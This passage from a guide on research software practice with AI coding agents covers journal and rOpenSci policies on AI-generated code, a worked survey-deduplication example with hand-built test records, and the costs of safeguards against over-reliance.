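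JOSS has also changed which software it will consider. Its old benchmark was about three months of a developer's time, but *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (Smith, 2026) explains that AI can now sometimes produce that much code in days or hours. Editors therefore look for evidence of research value, thoughtful design and good practice, such as thorough tests. A project developed in private needs at least six months of public history before submission. Contributions from outside the original team are welcome but not essential, so lone developers can still qualify. JOSS does not accept single-use code, which rules out the student's pipeline and probably most scripts written for a single thesis.

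rOpenSci, a community that reviews software for the R programming language, accepts projects at an earlier stage. Under the policy in rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), authors describe how they used AI and affirm that they carefully reviewed what it generated. rOpenSci doesn't want its volunteers to put more thought into a program than its author did, and it warns that heavy AI use may make reviewers harder to find. pyOpenSci, a similar community for Python, also wants disclosure so that its volunteers aren't the first people to review generated code.

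Disclosure is most useful when it directs a reviewer to a likely weak spot. In one of rOpenSci's examples, the authors state that they aren't very proficient in C and had AI write most of their C code, which might lead reviewers to look harder at the tests for that code. The student can do the same for any outside reader by pointing out the code they understand least.

### Removing duplicate survey records

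The request "remove duplicate records" leaves at least four questions open:

- Is the student counting people or households?
- What shows that two records came from the same person?
- If someone gave two different answers, which one counts?
- What should happen when the data can't settle the matter?

These are methodological decisions, because the answers depend on what the student wants to find out and can change the result. It is best to make them before seeing any percentages, because the student might otherwise drift toward the rule that gives the most interesting finding.

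Suppose the student decides to count people. The student treats two records with the same email address and birth year as the same person and keeps the latest one. Email was optional, so two blank addresses are never treated as a match. The agent can do the rest, including writing the code, running it and counting how many records each rule removes.

The student then makes up eight records and works out the right result by hand. Using made-up records also means the agent doesn't need the respondents' personal data.

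| Record | Email | Birth year | Time | Would leave? | What happened | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana@ | 1980 | 10:02 | Yes | First click on "submit" | Yes |
| 2 | ana@ | 1980 | 10:02 | Yes | Accidental second click | No |
| 3 | lee@ | 1975 | 11:15 | Yes | One of a couple | Yes |
| 4 | lee@ | 1978 | 11:40 | No | The other, using the same address | Yes |
| 5 | sam@ | 1990 | 14:00 | No | Chose the wrong answer | No |
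| 6 | sam@ | 1990 | 14:20 | Yes | Corrected it | Yes |
| 7 | (blank) | 1962 | 15:05 | No | Gave no address | Yes |
| 8 | (blank) | 1969 | 16:30 | No | Gave no address | Yes |

Six records should remain, and half of those people would leave home. An agent that received only the original request could reasonably have chosen a different rule:

| Rule | Records left | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The student's rule | 6 | 50% |
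| Remove only identical records | 7 | 43% |
| Keep the first record for each email address | 4 | 50% |
| Match email and birth year, but keep the first record | 6 | 33% |

Keeping the first record for each address is an easy mistake to make. Pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables, keeps the first of any duplicates by default. It also treats blank entries as equal, so it would treat everyone who gave no address as one person.

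The student's test has to compare the whole output with the six expected records. A test that checked only the percentage would pass the rule that keeps one record per address, and one that checked only the number of records would pass the last rule in the table. Barnes's method would expose the second weakness, because the test would still pass when it should fail after the student changed "keep the latest" to "keep the first".

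In the real survey, the mistake could be hard to see. Suppose 900 people answered, and 60% of the 800 who gave an address would leave home, compared with 30% of the 100 who didn't. The true figure for all 900 is 57%. If the pipeline merges the 100 people without an address into one person, the figure becomes 60%, which looks just as plausible.

There is also some evidence against leaving these judgments to the agent. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) planted errors in financial, clinical and environmental data and tested seven ways of finding them. A conventional program with fixed checks did best, with an F1 score of 0.561 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, rewarding errors found and penalizing false alarms). The best setup with a language model scored 0.421. It made no harmful changes to the data, but it made no direct repairs either. A sensible division of labor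 is to have the agent write fixed checks and the pipeline set doubtful records aside instead of deleting them.

Current agents can probably spot matching records easily. Even in *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), some language models reliably found exact duplicates, though others never accounted for inexact ones. But no agent can tell from the table alone whether two similar records came from one person or two.

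### What to record and what to ask an outside reader

The student's decision note can be short: "Counting people. Same email and birth year means same person, keep latest. Rejected one record per email because couples share addresses." It belongs in the repository with the code, the eight test records, the prompts and the name of the model. The student also keeps the original survey file unchanged and has the pipeline save every record it removes, with the reason.

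The outside reader could be the student's supervisor or anyone who has run a household survey, and they don't need to read code. The student first shows them the eight records without the last two columns and asks which records they would keep, because a reader who saw the answers first might simply agree. The reader then looks at the decision note, the number of records removed for each reason, and a small random sample of those records.

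Someone experienced with surveys might ask about couples who share an address and were born in the same year. The student's rule would delete one partner's response, and the test wouldn't catch it because the student didn't think to include such a couple. The student also can't tell from the data whether two matching responses came from a couple or from one person who resubmitted the form to correct an answer, as Sam did.

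The student can still find out whether this matters. Suppose 40 pairs of records have the same address and birth year but different submission times, and the student has counted each pair as one person. If every pair were a couple, there would be 940 people instead of 900, and between 54% and 59% of them would leave home, depending on the answers in the 40 extra records. The student can report that range alongside the 57%, or email those 40 addresses to ask whether one person or two responded.

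### What each safeguard costs

The times below are rough guesses for a pipeline of this size.

| Safeguard | Risk it mainly limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the current role | Over-reliance, perhaps slightly | Almost nothing |
| Deciding the rules before the agent starts | Over-reliance and loss of understanding | Half an hour |
| Testing on a few records with a known answer | Over-reliance | An hour |
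| Breaking the code on purpose | Over-reliance on weak tests | 15 minutes |
| Waiting before checking | Over-reliance | Days or weeks of delay |
| Keeping notes with the code | Loss of understanding | A few minutes a day, plus keeping them current |
| Writing the matching rule by hand | Failure to build skill | An hour or two, more for a beginner |
| Asking an outside reader | Over-reliance, and failure to build skill if the reader explains | Half an hour of someone else's time |
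| Publishing the prompts | Little for the student, but helps later readers find mistakes | Removing private information first |

Most of these safeguards limit over-reliance, but the student could use all of them and still learn very little programming, so it is worth writing at least one important piece of code by hand. The matching rule is a good choice because it is only a few lines long and the result depends on it.

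A student with only two hours should probably spend them deciding the rules, making the small test and showing the records to an outside reader. Suppose one vague cleaning request in five produces a wrong rule, these three steps catch 60% of wrong rules, and each one they miss leads to 40 hours of repeated analysis. The steps then save an average of 4.8 hours (0.2 × 0.6 × 40) for two hours of work.
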